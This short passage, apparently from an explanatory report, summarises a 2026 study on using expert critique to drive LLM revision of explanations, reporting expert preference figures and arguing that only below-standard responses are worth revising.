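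It may be better not to revise every explanation. *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026) recommends revising only responses that fall below a usable standard. Experts who preferred a response revised from human criticism said that it needed no further work 52% of the time, compared with 42% for those who preferred the original, but the difference was not statistically significant. The stronger argument is that revising a good explanation can improve it only a little and can make it worse, as the example of the woman in the brown jacket shows.
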